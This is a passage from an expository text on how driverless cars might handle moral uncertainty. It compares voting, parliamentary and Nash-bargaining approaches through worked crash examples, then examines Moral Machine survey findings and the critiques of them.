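$$B(a) = \sum_{T} p(T)\,b(a,T)$$

With three options, the best gets 2 points, the second 1 and the worst 0.

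| Action | Fewest deaths | No redirecting | Passengers first | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit the barrier | 0.40 × 1 | 0.35 × 2 | 0.25 × 0 | 1.10 |
| Swerve | 0.40 × 2 | 0.35 × 0 | 0.25 × 1 | 1.05 |
| Stay on course | 0.40 × 0 | 0.35 × 1 | 0.25 × 2 | 0.85 |

Hitting the barrier wins narrowly. If the designer moved 0.02 of her credence from the theory that bans redirecting to the one that favors the fewest deaths, swerving would win by 1.09 to 1.08, and few people know their moral credences that precisely.

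The Borda count also treats every step in a ranking as equally large, worth one point. For someone who puts passengers first, the step from staying on course to swerving is small, since the passengers survive either way, but the step from swerving to hitting the barrier kills both. A designer who chose voting because she couldn't measure such differences has therefore assumed that they are all the same.

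She could instead compare the options two at a time. The barrier beats staying on course by 0.75 to 0.25, staying beats swerving by 0.60 to 0.40, and swerving beats the barrier by 0.65 to 0.35. These results form a cycle in which every option loses to another, which voting theorists call the Condorcet paradox. Tarsney (2019), in *Normative uncertainty and social choice*, prefers a rule based on pairwise comparisons to the Borda count, and uses a stronger test of when one option defeats another. On one test of this sort, an option defeats a rival only if it also beats everything that the rival beats. No option in the cycle defeats another on this test, so all three remain acceptable and the designer still has to pick one.

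### When an option disappears

Now suppose the car can no longer stay on course. Swerving then scores 0.65 and the barrier 0.35, so the car swerves and kills the bystander. As with normalised scores, removing an option the car had already rejected changes its choice.

The reversal happens because the Borda count measures how far apart two options are by the number of options ranked between them. The no-redirecting theory ranked staying on course between hitting the barrier and swerving into the bystander, which gave the barrier a two-point lead over swerving on that theory. Removing the option to stay on course cut the lead to one point, although swerving had not become any less wrong.

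Another voting rule would not solve the problem. Because the two-way votes form a circle, any option a rule selects would lose a two-way vote to one of the others, and it does lose once the third option is removed. My Favourite Theory avoids this because one theory always decides. The economist Kenneth Arrow showed that the difficulty is general. Roughly, if a rule for ranking three or more options respects unanimous preferences and compares each pair only by how the voters rank that pair, one voter must be a dictator.

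The designer could score a fixed list of options in advance and have the car take the highest-scoring one available. The barrier would then keep its 1.10 when staying on course became impossible. But the result would depend on which options she lists. Suppose she includes two ways of swerving, both of which kill the bystander, and every theory ranks the second just below the first. With four options, the better swerve scores 2.05, while the barrier and staying on course score 1.45 each, so the car swerves because the list includes two versions of swerving. Giving near-copies less weight would help here too, but on a real road she would need to decide which of thousands of trajectories count as copies.

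### A parliament of moral theories

Counting votes takes the rankings as fixed, but people who negotiate can sometimes find an arrangement that suits them all better. In *Moral uncertainty – towards a solution?*, Bostrom (2009) suggested imagining a parliament in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to the decision-maker's credence in it. The delegates bargain for each other's support and then vote, and the decision-maker follows the result. The designer's parliament would have 40 delegates for fewest deaths, 35 for no redirecting and 25 for passengers first.

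In an ordinary parliament, 51 delegates can ignore the other 49. Bostrom avoids this by having the delegates believe that each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes, so even a small group is worth bargaining with. In fact, the option with the most votes always wins, so the decision-maker never ends up with something that hardly any delegate supports. Real politicians would eventually notice the deception, but these delegates are imaginary, so the model can stipulate that they don't. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, tentatively recommend the same arrangement.

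Newberry and Ord illustrate the parliament with Kira, who is choosing her dinner. She has a credence of 0.4 in a view on which only human welfare matters, 0.3 in one that also counts vertebrates, 0.1 in one that counts all animals, and 0.2 in an absolute ban on eating pork. She would most enjoy a pork pie, then linguine with clams, then lentil curry. Her favourite theory recommends the pie, and the linguine is the dish most likely to be permissible. Newberry and Ord expect the parliament to settle on the curry, because 60 of its 100 delegates strongly oppose the pie and none strongly oppose the curry.

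The brake-failure case has no compromise like the curry, because each option comes last on some theory. If the delegates make no deals, swerving wins with 40 votes. But the passengers-first delegates badly want to avoid the barrier and care less whether the car swerves or stays on course. They could threaten to vote for swerving unless the no-redirecting delegates vote to stay. Giving in would reduce the apparent chance of swerving from 65 percent to 40 percent, so the no-redirecting delegates might agree, and staying on course would win by 60 votes to 40.

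The fewest-deaths delegates would hate that result, so they could offer to move 30 of their votes to the barrier if the no-redirecting delegates vote for it too. Both groups would expect to do better than under the previous deal, and the car would hit the barrier. Each of the three outcomes can therefore result from a plausible round of bargaining. The designer would need rules about threats and when the talks end. Newberry and Ord concede that fully specifying the parliament may be about as hard as working out the ideal form of government.

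They also argue that a parliament is better than averaging at finding compromises. Suppose one option scores 10 on one theory and 0 on another, a second scores 0 and 10, and a third scores 4 and 4. However the designer weights the theories, one of the first two options has a higher weighted average than the third. Delegates might well choose the third, because neither group would have to accept an option it could barely tolerate. But a coin toss between the first two would give each group 5 on average, so delegates who judge gambles by their average score should prefer the coin toss to the third option, unless the rules forbid gambling.

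Delegates can also propose new options, which may be their most useful role. Yaacov (2025), in *Normative Moral Pluralism for AI*, objects that systems which add up scores from several moral perspectives "flatten the moral landscape". He imagines a care robot with a confused patient who is resisting essential treatment and endangering himself and others. Sedating him would keep everyone safe but could harm his dignity, while leaving him alone would respect his autonomy but protect nobody. Thinking through the conflict could lead the robot to combine a mild sedative with gentle guidance and reassurance, an option that a vote between heavy sedation and no intervention would never produce. A car with failed brakes can't deliberate like this in the moment, but its designer can spend months doing so beforehand. Yaacov suggests using a slow, deliberating system to train a faster one.

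### Nash bargaining

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, replace the imaginary debate with a formula from economics, the Nash bargaining solution. The decision-maker treats the theories as parties to a negotiation and chooses the action, or lottery between actions, that maximises

$$\prod_{i} \bigl(u_i(a) - d_i\bigr)^{p_i}$$

Here $u_i(a)$ is the score of action $a$ on theory $i$, $p_i$ is the credence in that theory, and $d_i$ is the theory's score if bargaining fails. The values of $d_i$ together form the disagreement point, and the chosen action must score at least $d_i$ on every theory $i$.

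The formula requires more information than the Borda count because it depends on how far apart the options are under each theory. But it doesn't require a way to convert one theory's scores into another's. If the designer multiplies all of one theory's scores by a million, every product grows by the same factor and the same action wins.

Two people negotiating over a house can say what will happen if they fail to agree. Moral theories don't really negotiate, so the designer has to invent this outcome, called the disagreement point. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider several options. Each theory could get its worst available score, or the average score it would get if the designer picked a theory at random, in proportion to her credences, and followed it. The disagreement point could also be whatever happens if the decision-maker does nothing.

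The choice can matter a great deal. To keep the sums short, suppose that the designer goes back to credences of 0.6 in minimising deaths and 0.4 in a simple ban on redirecting harm. Counting up from the worst option on each theory, staying on course scores 0 and 1, the barrier 1 and 1, and swerving 2 and 0. If the disagreement point is 0 for both theories, the barrier has a product of 1 and the other two actions have 0. A lottery does slightly better. With a probability $q$ of swerving and $1-q$ of hitting the barrier, the product is

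$$(1+q)^{0.6}\,(1-q)^{0.4}$$

which is highest when $q$ is 0.2. Other disagreement points lead to other lotteries.

| If the talks fail, each theory gets | Chance of swerving | Chance of hitting the barrier |
|---|---|---|
| Its worst score among all three actions | 20% | 80% |
| Its worst score between swerving and the barrier | 60% | 40% |
| Its score for staying on course | 0% | 100% |

The second row leaves out staying on course because the barrier is at least as good on both theories and better on one. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt see a reason to set the disagreement point this way, since an action nobody should choose then can't affect the result. In the third row, failed talks would already give supporters of the ban everything they want, so they have no reason to accept any risk to the bystander. His chance of dying ranges from 0 to 60 percent, although the credences and scores are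 the same in every row. The designer no longer needs $k$, but the disagreement point is just as hard to justify.

The third row would also be the same if her credence in the ban were only 0.01. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt find that bargaining is less prone to fanaticism than averaging, but does not avoid it completely. A theory that she thinks almost certainly false can still determine the choice if the outcome of failing to agree is good enough by that theory's standards.

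The Nash formula's use of lotteries is also awkward. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, discuss the attractive idea that a morally uncertain philanthropist should split her donations between charities in proportion to her credence in the theories that recommend them. The Nash formula can justify splitting the money, but it can equally justify a weighted coin toss that sends everything to one charity. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that most people who like splitting would be content with the coin toss. A designer can't split a single crash between theories, so the only sharing the formula allows there is a random choice.

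### One emergency or a whole policy

Bargaining works best when there are several decisions to trade. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give the example of Jenny, who must either kill one person or let two die, and must also give a million dollars either to homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. She gives equal credence to total utilitarianism and common-sense morality. Total utilitarianism slightly favours killing the one and strongly favours reducing extinction risk. Common-sense morality strongly opposes the killing and slightly favours helping the homeless. If Jenny applies the formula to each choice separately, she should toss a fair coin both times. If she considers the choices together, she should let the two die and give the money to reducing extinction risk, which satisfies each theory's stronger preference.

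Something similar could happen with a fleet of driverless lorries. Suppose a lorry is heading for three pedestrians in 90 of every 100 emergencies, and for a bus stop with 31 people in the other 10. It can always swerve and kill one bystander instead. Here, the ban on redirecting harm means steering into as few bystanders as possible.

| Policy | Lives saved, compared with never swerving | Bystanders spared, compared with always swerving |
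|---|---|---|
| Always swerve | 480 | 0 |
| Swerve only for the bus stop | 300 | 90 |
| Swerve only for the pedestrians | 180 | 10 |
| Never swerve | 0 | 100 |

Suppose the credences are again 0.6 in minimising deaths and 0.4 in the ban, and each theory gets its worst score if bargaining fails. If the designer bargains over the two kinds of emergency separately, the lorry swerves with a probability of 0.6 in both. On average, that saves 288 lives and spares 40 bystanders. If she bargains over the whole policy, the lorry swerves only for the bus stop, which is better according to both theories.

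Bargaining among moral theories is far better suited to designing a fleet than to deciding a single crash. One car will probably never face an emergency that requires trading off lives, and if it faced only one, delegates representing the theories would have nothing to exchange. A fleet's designer decides how thousands of vehicles will behave in many kinds of emergency, so she can follow one theory in some kinds and concede others to a rival theory.

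However, the trade is between theories, and the people in the road gain nothing from it. The bystander who dies near the bus stop is not compensated by the survival of 90 others. Some defenders of the ban would also refuse the deal. They think nobody may steer a lorry into a safe person, even to prevent ten other lorries from doing the same, so a policy with 10 such killings is still forbidden.

The designer must also decide which decisions the bargain covers. It could cover all the crash rules, or also speed, following distance and the gap left for cyclists. Newberry and Ord describe a dilemma here. If a decision-maker convenes the parliament for one narrow choice at a time, she can end up with a series of decisions that is worse than some other series on every theory. Considering all her decisions at once avoids this but is far too complicated. They recommend using common sense about when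 to convene the parliament. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt are more concerned, because any boundary short of including every decision seems arbitrary and can affect the result. They tentatively conclude that bargaining is inferior to at least one version of averaging.

The boundary may be less arbitrary for a car company than for Jenny, because a company releases its software in versions and could treat everything in one version as a single package. But deals would have to remain in force after updates. If the no-redirecting delegates accept swerving at bus stops in return for a rule about pedestrians, and an engineer changes the pedestrian rule six months later, those delegates have given something up for nothing.

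Voting on one decision at a time has the same weakness, even without lotteries. Gustafsson argues in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* that My Favourite Theory, the Borda count and several other rules can lead someone through a series of choices that is worse than an alternative series on every theory she has any credence in. With credences of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, any two theories can outvote the third. Suppose there are three yes-or-no decisions, and each theory has 5 points at stake in a different one and 1 point in each of the others. If each theory is outvoted on its 5-point decision and wins the other two, it gains 2 points and loses 5, totalling −3. Reversing all three decisions would give every theory +3.

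### Voting by machines that learn

In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2020) built voting into agents, programs that learn by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. The agents moved around a small grid while a trolley advanced one square at a time towards a group of people. An agent that reached a switch in time could divert the trolley towards one bystander. In other versions, it could push a large man onto the track, sometimes after lying to the guard protecting him.

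The first method, Nash voting, gave each theory its own learner and the same budget of votes to spend during an episode. The agent took the action with the most votes after weighting them by credence. The learners competed, so Nash voting is not the same as maximising the Nash product. When there was only one trolley, saving votes did not benefit either learner. Each spent its whole budget on the action its theory ranked highest, so the theory with more credence won regardless of how many people were on the track.

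Ecoffet and Lehman then gave the agents two trolley problems in a row, without telling them beforehand how many people the second would threaten. The agents saved some votes when the first choice was relatively unimportant, and the number of people began to affect the result. As in the lorry example, trading required more than one emergency.

Nash voting was also bad at compromise. In one test, the agent could push the large man, divert the trolley towards two people or do nothing. Pushing scored −1 on the utilitarian theory and −4 on the deontological one, diverting scored −2 and −1, and doing nothing scored −1 per person hit and 0. Diverting seems a sensible compromise when many people are on the track, but the agents practically never chose it, because slightly more credence in one theory was enough for that theory to determine the outcome.

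Ecoffet and Lehman's second method equalises the variance of the theories' scores, as MacAskill and colleagues recommend. Normalising a single choice between two options removes information about the stakes, but they measured the variance across all the situations an agent would meet. Suppose the trolley threatens two people in half of those situations and ten in the other half. Diverting it kills one person, which scores −1 on both theories. Doing nothing scores 0 on the deontological theory and −2 or −10 on the utilitarian one. With a credence of 0.6 in utilitarianism, the agent will divert the trolley to save ten people but not to save two, which seems a reasonable response to the stakes.

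Ecoffet and Lehman then gave the agent a "doomsday" action, which scored −300 on the utilitarian theory and −10 on the deontological one. No agent had any reason to choose it, but it spread out the utilitarian scores so much that the difference between one victim and ten became small after normalisation. In the simplified example, this raises the credence in utilitarianism needed to save the ten from about 0.42 to 0.78, so the same agent now lets them die. Ecoffet and Lehman found this kind of reversal in their own experiments, though Nash voting was unaffected. They don't say which method is best, and suspect that designers will have to choose between methods with different faults.

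The grid is far simpler than a road, and the researchers wrote the moral scores themselves, so the results can't show that a car would make good decisions using either method. But they do show that the problem with irrelevant options occurs in working software as well as in theory.

### Parliaments built from people's choices

Other researchers have tried to get the theories or the credences from data. In *Computer Says I Don't Know* (2021), Martinho, Kroesen and Chorus use a latent class choice model, a statistical method that sorts people into a few groups with different priorities to explain their choices. The groups stand in for moral theories. If the model found that 70 percent of people cared mostly about safety and 30 percent mostly about fairness, a machine could have credences of 0.7 and 0.3 in those two outlooks. The researchers imagined two AI systems in charge of transport policy,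 one morally certain and one morally uncertain, and identified cases in which they would choose different policies. Those cases show that moral uncertainty can affect a machine's decisions, but not which system decides better.

The sorting happens before the machine has to act, so it doesn't slow it down. But the groups are based on people's choices, and two people may make the same choice for different reasons. Someone who opposes a new road because it would destroy a village could be grouped with someone who opposes it because it would cost too much.

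In *Normative uncertainty and societal preferences*, Kuilman, Andriamahery and colleagues (2023) studied 51,122 respondents to the Moral Machine survey who had each judged 13 crash dilemmas. They checked how often each person's choices fitted six principles. Three were forms of utilitarianism: saving the most living things, the most humans or the most years of human life. To count years of life, they assumed that children were 10, adults 35 and seniors 60, and that everyone would live to 85, so saving one child counted the same as saving three seniors. The other three principles were to sacrifice the passengers before any pedestrian, to do the same but avoid swerving when sacrificing the passengers wasn't possible, and to save pedestrians who were crossing legally.

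Kuilman and colleagues treated the share of a respondent's choices that clearly fitted a principle as that respondent's credence in it, and used the average credences to fill a parliament of 100 seats. The delegates did not debate or make deals. They voted on the dilemmas by majority, by the Borda count, or by letting the largest group decide, and the researchers counted how many of the six principles each result respected or violated. They also ran the votes with a separate parliament for each respondent.

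The Borda count seemed to do best on average, but Kuilman and colleagues caution against drawing strong conclusions from this. The number of principles respected varied widely between dilemmas, with a standard deviation of about 1. Even so, with so many respondents, the lead is unlikely to be due to chance. Their main worry is that the lead depends on how they defined the principles and which ones they left out. They omitted virtue ethics, for instance, because they couldn't express it as a formula.

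Another, simpler reason for caution is that every dilemma had only two options. Delegates using the Borda count gave each option 1, 0 or −1, which amounts to majority voting with abstentions. The dilemmas therefore did not test the use of second and third places, which distinguishes the Borda count from a majority vote. Testing the Borda count would require dilemmas with at least three options, like the brake-failure case, where it picks the barrier and a vote for first choices picks swerving.

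The method of filling the seats creates a further problem, because a single choice could fit several principles and each of them got credit for it. Suppose that saving the most humans and protecting legal pedestrians each fit 60 percent of choices, so each gets 50 seats. If the researchers then add a second version of saving the most humans that fits the same choices, the two versions together get 67 seats and protecting legal pedestrians gets 33. Saving the most humans now has a two-thirds majority, although no respondent has changed their mind.

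## What people say a vehicle should do

The Moral Machine, which Kuilman and colleagues used to fill their parliament, is the largest survey of what people want driverless cars to do. One of its main findings is a strong preference for saving the young over the old, but people could choose between only two answers to each question. When later researchers added a third answer, some of the preferences shrank and others almost disappeared.

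### How the Moral Machine worked

The Moral Machine website went online on 23 June 2016. In *Inside the Moral Machine*, Awad and Dsouza recall that it was only meant to accompany a paper published that day, and that it crashed within thirty minutes. The researchers did not select a sample. Anyone who found the site could take part, and users could share a summary of their choices on social networks, which presumably brought in their friends. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports that by the end of 2017 the site had collected 39.61 million decisions in ten languages from 233 countries and territories.

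In the 2018 results, 2.3 million people made those decisions, or about 17 each. That figure comes from the reporting summary attached to the published article; the article itself says only "millions". Kuilman and colleagues instead give 1.3 million, a number that project members had used in 2017 while they were still collecting data. Some popular accounts say four million.

Each session consisted of 13 dilemmas in which a car's brakes had failed and it could stay on course or swerve. Either choice would certainly kill one group of up to five characters and spare the other. Users clicked on the outcome they preferred. Twelve of the dilemmas covered six features, with two dilemmas for each: humans or pets, more or fewer characters, younger or older, women or men, fit or unfit, and higher or lower social status. Which group would die if the car stayed on course, whether one group was inside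 the car, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally all varied at random. The thirteenth dilemma was completely random. Even excluding the completely random dilemmas, there were about 26 million possibilities.

Researchers can tell little about a user's reasons from a single answer. In the article's example, staying on course kills two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal, while swerving kills the passengers, a man, a woman and a boy. Someone who chooses to stay on course may want to save the younger group or the passengers, may think the pedestrians should have waited, or may just dislike swerving. The researchers could separate these reasons only by comparing many answers to scenarios that combined the features differently.

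Their measure is called the average marginal component effect. For age, it is

$$\Delta P = \sum_{r} w(r)\,\bigl[P(\text{spared} \mid \text{younger}, r) - P(\text{spared} \mid \text{older}, r)\bigr]$$

where $r$ is a combination of the background features and $w(r)$ is the weight it gets. Suppose that users spare the younger group 80 percent of the time when there are no crossing signals and 70 percent when there are. The differences are 0.6 and 0.4, so with equal weights the effect is 0.5. If the site had shown three times as many dilemmas without signals, and nobody had corrected for it, the effect would have come out at 0.55. The real site did show more dilemmas without signals, and Awad and colleagues reweighted the answers to allow for this.

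The actual effect for age was 0.49. Every dilemma about age made users choose between sparing a younger group and sparing an older one, so an effect of 0.49 means they spared the younger group about 75 percent of the time.

### What the choices showed

The three strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The next strongest were for sparing people who crossed legally, people of higher status, fit people, women, and pedestrians over passengers. The weakest preference was for staying on course, with an effect of 0.06, which means users chose to stay about 53 percent of the time. The four characters users spared most often were a baby, a girl, a boy and a pregnant woman.

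This ranking partly reflects how the researchers paired the victims. They nearly always put young against old and women against men, but they could also have put one young group against another. One young group would then live and one would die whatever the user chose, so the young would survive exactly half the time. If half the dilemmas about age were like this, the young would survive about 62 percent of the time overall and the old 38 percent, and the effect would drop from 0.49 to about 0.245. Awad and colleagues say that including such pairs would halve the effects for species, age, gender, fitness and status, but leave the effect for number unchanged. Even if users answered the original dilemmas the same way, saving more lives would then almost certainly overtake saving humans as the strongest preference.

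The participants may also not represent the wider public. Among users who gave their details, only 27 percent were women, and most were in their twenties or thirties and had been to college. Awad and colleagues split 492,921 users by age, gender, education, income, politics and religion, and found no group whose average preference was the opposite of everyone else's. Men, for instance, also preferred to spare women, but less strongly than women did. When the researchers reweighted the American answers to match census data, the direction and order of the effects stayed the same, except for the weak preference between pedestrians and passengers.

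These checks are reassuring, but they cover only the traits that the researchers measured. People who seek out a game about fatal crashes may differ from their neighbours in ways that no census records. The large sample doesn't solve this problem. The age effect's standard error of 0.0008 measures only how much the estimate would vary across equally large samples of the same kind of user, not how much those users differ from people who would never visit the site. Awad and colleagues warn policymakers not to treat the data as definitive evidence of what society prefers.

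### Three groups of countries

Awad and colleagues calculated the nine effects for each of the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents. They put the effects on a common scale and grouped the countries with the most similar scores, which produced three large clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The Southern cluster consists of Latin America, France and some places with a history of French influence.

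The preferences for saving the young and people of higher status were much weaker in the Eastern cluster than elsewhere and strongest in the Southern one. Southern countries also strongly preferred to spare women and fit people, and had a weaker preference for sparing humans over pets. The preferences for pedestrians over passengers and for people who crossed legally were about equally strong in all three clusters. The scores measure how far a country is from the average country, so a low Eastern score for age does not mean that people there would rather save the old.

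Awad and colleagues found that a country's preferences also correlated with its culture, institutions and economy. People in individualistic countries had a stronger preference for saving the larger group. People in poorer countries with weaker institutions were more tolerant of pedestrians who crossed illegally, perhaps because they were more used to seeing people break rules. In countries with more income inequality, people favoured high-status characters more. The further a country was from the United States on a general measure of cultural distance, the more its moral preferences tended to differ from American ones (a correlation of 0.49). Random clicking would be unlikely to produce these patterns, so they are the best evidence that the survey measured something real, though they don't establish what causes the differences between countries.

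The position of any one small country is less certain. If 101 respondents each completed one session, they would give about 200 answers on age, leaving a margin of error of roughly 0.12 on the country's age effect. The clusters as a whole look more reliable. They reappeared when the researchers used only answers from people who had seen the pictures but not the written descriptions, which rules out translation as the cause.

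Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) report a second survey in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, with 70,000 responses to three dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save several. People in different countries ranked the dilemmas similarly but differed considerably in how acceptable they found the sacrifice, which supports the general picture that preferences point in the same direction across countries but vary in strength.

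### Complaints about the cases

In *MIT's moral machine project is a psychological roadblock to self-driving cars*, Furey and Hill (2020) object that the Moral Machine left out cases that would have made people hesitate to maximise survivors. In one of their examples, a car that cannot stop must hit either a vehicle whose passenger is wearing a seat belt or one whose passenger is not. A car programmed to save the most lives would hit the belted passenger's vehicle because she is more likely to survive, so she would be worse off for having been careful. Furey and Hill think that leaving out such cases created a false conflict between the cars people consider moral and the cars they would buy.

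The critics have a point about the selection. The site had a separate section with three classic trolley cases, one of them set on a bridge, but the nine published preferences don't draw on it. The critics' complaint that the project failed to control for the order of the cases seems mistaken. Awad and colleagues varied the order between sessions, and the effects were stable wherever a dilemma came in the sequence.

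Furey and Hill also say that the pictures were ambiguous. Some relatives of one of them disagreed about whether a figure with a medical symbol was a doctor or a patient, and so judged the case differently. But users could click for a written description, and those who did had stronger preferences than those who relied on the pictures. They may just have been more careful people, but confusion about the pictures still probably weakened the results and is unlikely to have produced them.

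### The missing third answer

The two-answer format is a more serious problem. Suppose 100 people all believe a car should ignore gender. If they have to choose between killing a man and killing a woman, 80 of them might save the woman out of habit or courtesy. The effect would be 0.6, which would look like strong public demand for cars that favour women, even though none of the 100 wants such a car.

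Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, tested whether people answer differently when they can choose equal treatment. They recruited samples roughly matching the populations of the United States and the United Kingdom, and kept 2,352 people after excluding those who failed attention checks. About half had to say which of two groups a car should kill, and the others could also answer that the car should treat both groups equally. When the groups were men and women, 87.7 percent of those who had to pick a group chose to save the women, while 97.9 percent of those with the extra option chose equal treatment.

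Participants might have chosen the third answer only because it did not mention killing. Bigman and Gray therefore ran a second study with 843 Americans, in which the third answer said that the car should decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. In this version, 92.6 percent still chose it for gender, 88.8 percent for fitness and 84.7 percent for status. But 53.1 percent wanted the car to spare people crossing legally over people crossing illegally. In a third study, 993 people chose between a car that considered only the situation, such as how many people were in danger, and a car that also considered age, gender and status. Of the participants, 89.9 percent chose the first car.

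Bigman and Gray ask what would happen if the Moral Machine had made people choose between black and white victims. The combined answers might well have revealed a racial bias, but nobody would infer that the public wants cars to discriminate by race. The same caution seems right for the answers about gender and status, because a choice between two people can reveal a bias that the person choosing would be ashamed to see in a machine.

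### The reply from the Moral Machine's authors

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, concede that users of their site could not say outright that a feature should not count, but point out that users could still ignore it. Someone who thought age irrelevant could let the car stay on course every time. Because the site randomly chose which group was in the car's path, she would spare the young half the time and add nothing to the age effect. If millions of people had done this, age would have come last among the nine preferences.

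Many users could have ignored age without age having the smallest effect. An effect of 0.49 would result if 51 percent of users ignored age and the other 49 percent always saved the young, or if every user saved the young about three times out of four. The average is the same in both cases, so it cannot show how many people want a car to consider age.

Awad and colleagues also criticise the wording of Bigman and Gray's first study. The first two answers described killing children or killing elderly people, while the third, neutral answer described treating their lives equally. It could just as accurately have been worded to say that the car should "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people", and presumably fewer people would then have chosen it. The second study gives some support to this, as its less flattering wording reduced the share choosing the neutral answer by 16 to 27 percentage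 points on half of the questions.

They then report their own data from sliders that users could set for each of the nine features after the 13 dilemmas. One slider, for example, had a baby at one end and an elderly person at the other, and the middle meant that age should make no difference. Among 585,531 users, the most common position was away from the middle for sparing humans, more lives, the young, and people who crossed legally. It was in the middle for gender, fitness, staying on course, and pedestrians versus passengers.

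Social status was the only feature on which users' slider answers clearly differed from their choices in the dilemmas. They had favoured people of higher status, but on the slider they most often said that status should not count. Awad and colleagues take this as a sign of a bias that users would not want a car to act on. Bigman and Gray had suggested something very similar about the other personal features.

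The sliders also favoured users' earlier choices, because each one started at a position that the site had estimated from those choices. People who had just saved a series of children found the age slider already set towards the baby. More than 99 percent of users moved at least one slider, but only about a third moved the least-used one. But users did move the status slider back to the middle, so the starting positions cannot have influenced them very strongly. The age result probably reflects a real preference among these users, though the sliders may exaggerate it.

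### Impartiality and decision rules

Two other groups studied random choice. In 2021, Julian De Freitas and Mina Cikara reported that cars programmed to kill members of a particular social group caused moral outrage, even among people who did not favour that group, and that cars choosing at random caused less. That same year, Anja Bodenschatz, Matthias Uhl and Gari Walkowitz found that people preferred random outcomes in imaginary cases and in decisions with real incentives. Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025), in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, think that all these studies, including Bigman's own with Gray, treated two different things as one.

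The first is impartiality, which here means leaving the personal characteristics of possible victims out of the decision. Paulo and colleagues take this idea from the philosopher Bernard Gert. A designer still needs a decision rule, and different impartial rules can lead to different actions. In the brake-failure case, for example, the car swerves if it must cause the fewest deaths, kills the three pedestrians if it must stay on course, and could take any of its three options if it chooses at random.

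Someone who tells a survey that a car should treat a man and a woman equally may mean that it should ignore gender, or that it should give them equal chances of survival. A car can do the first without doing the second. If it stays on course and kills a woman because she happens to be in front of it, the choice was impartial because her gender played no part, but she did not have the same chance of survival as the man on the other side of the road.

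Designers may also need to combine rules. Paulo and colleagues describe a car that will kill a mother and her child if it goes straight on. It can swerve left and kill only the child, or right and kill only the mother. Under the rule of fewest deaths, the car should swerve, but either direction is acceptable. A random choice among all three options would kill both people a third of the time. The sensible combination is to rule out going straight on and then choose at random between left and right.

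To see which rule people prefer, Paulo and colleagues showed 102 participants nine scenarios in random order in November 2023. In each, a car with faulty brakes had to kill either a child or an elderly person, a doctor or a homeless person, or a man or a woman. Participants could choose one of the two victims or an impartial option. Each pair appeared three times, with a different impartial option each time: staying on course, choosing at random, or alternating between the two kinds of victim from one crash to the next.

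| Scenarios | Chose the impartial answer |
|---|---|
| All nine | 68% |
| Man or woman | 90% |
| Doctor or homeless person | 74% |
| Child or elderly person | 41% |
| Impartial answer was staying on course | 76% |
| Impartial answer was random choice | 67% |
| Impartial answer was alternation | 61% |

The overall figure of 68 percent depends on the mix of questions. Without the three scenarios about age it would be 82 percent, and with more of them it would be lower. The differences between the rules are more informative. If participants had cared only about impartiality, the choice of impartial rule would not have mattered, but at least 15 percent of the answers changed when alternation replaced staying on course. Over many crashes, alternation and random choice would kill the same numbers of men and women, so the totals can't explain any preference for random choice over alternation. The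 gap between those two rules is small, though, and Paulo and colleagues tested each of them only against staying on course.

Paulo and colleagues suggest that people like staying on course because it involves no deliberate decision to kill someone. That seems plausible, but it makes the 76 percent harder to interpret. A participant who thinks that nobody should redirect harm onto a person who was safe would choose to stay on course even if she didn't care about impartiality. Such participants may account for some of the nine-point lead over random choice. This problem is hard to avoid because, as Paulo and colleagues acknowledge, a survey can test impartiality only together with some rule.

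### Why the answers on age differ

In this study, 41 percent of participants chose the impartial answer for age, and the other 59 percent wanted to save the child. In Bigman and Gray's studies, 77 percent and 61 percent preferred not to consider age. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, because the smaller gap is 20 points and the margin of error around 41 percent is about 10 points, even on a cautious calculation that counts each participant's three answers about age as one.

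The wording of the impartial answer seems a better explanation. It became less comforting from one study to the next.

| What the impartial answer said | Gender | Age |
|---|---|---|
| Treat both groups equally | 98% | 77% |
| Decide who lives and dies without considering personal features | 93% | 61% |
| Stay on course, choose at random or alternate | 90% | 41% |

The first version mentions no deaths, and the second mentions killing but not how the car will choose. In the third study, participants had to accept a definite procedure, and the answer in the alternation version stated that it would kill first one kind of victim and then the other. Treating a child and an old man equally is easier to support than a rule that will sometimes run over the child.

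The same changes in wording hardly affected the results for gender, which fell by 8 points, compared with 36 for age. Perhaps wording matters most when people are torn. Nearly everyone has a settled view that a car should not choose between men and women, and will look for the answer closest to it. On age, many people seem to want both to treat everyone alike and to save the child, and the wording reminds them of one wish or the other.

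The studies also differed in who took part and when, so this comparison isn't a proper experiment. Bigman and Gray surveyed thousands of people in 2019, while Paulo and colleagues surveyed 102 four years later. Paulo and colleagues also think the different procedures make their results on age hard to compare with the earlier ones. Someone could settle the matter fairly cheaply by randomly assigning the three wordings to people from the same sample.

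### What survives a change of question

The table compares the Moral Machine's dilemmas and its sliders with the surveys that offered a neutral answer.

| Feature | Two-answer dilemmas | Sliders | Neutral answer available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of lives | Strongly favour more | Favour more | Favour more |
| Humans or pets | Strongly favour humans | Favour humans | Not asked |
| Age | Strongly favour the young | Favour the young | Depends on wording |
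| Crossing legally | Favour the lawful | Favour the lawful | Depends on wording |
| Social status | Favour higher status | No difference | Mostly impartial |
| Gender | Favour women | No difference | Nearly all impartial |
| Fitness | Favour the fit | No difference | Mostly impartial |
| Staying on course | Barely favoured | No difference | Popular when the victims differ only in personal features |

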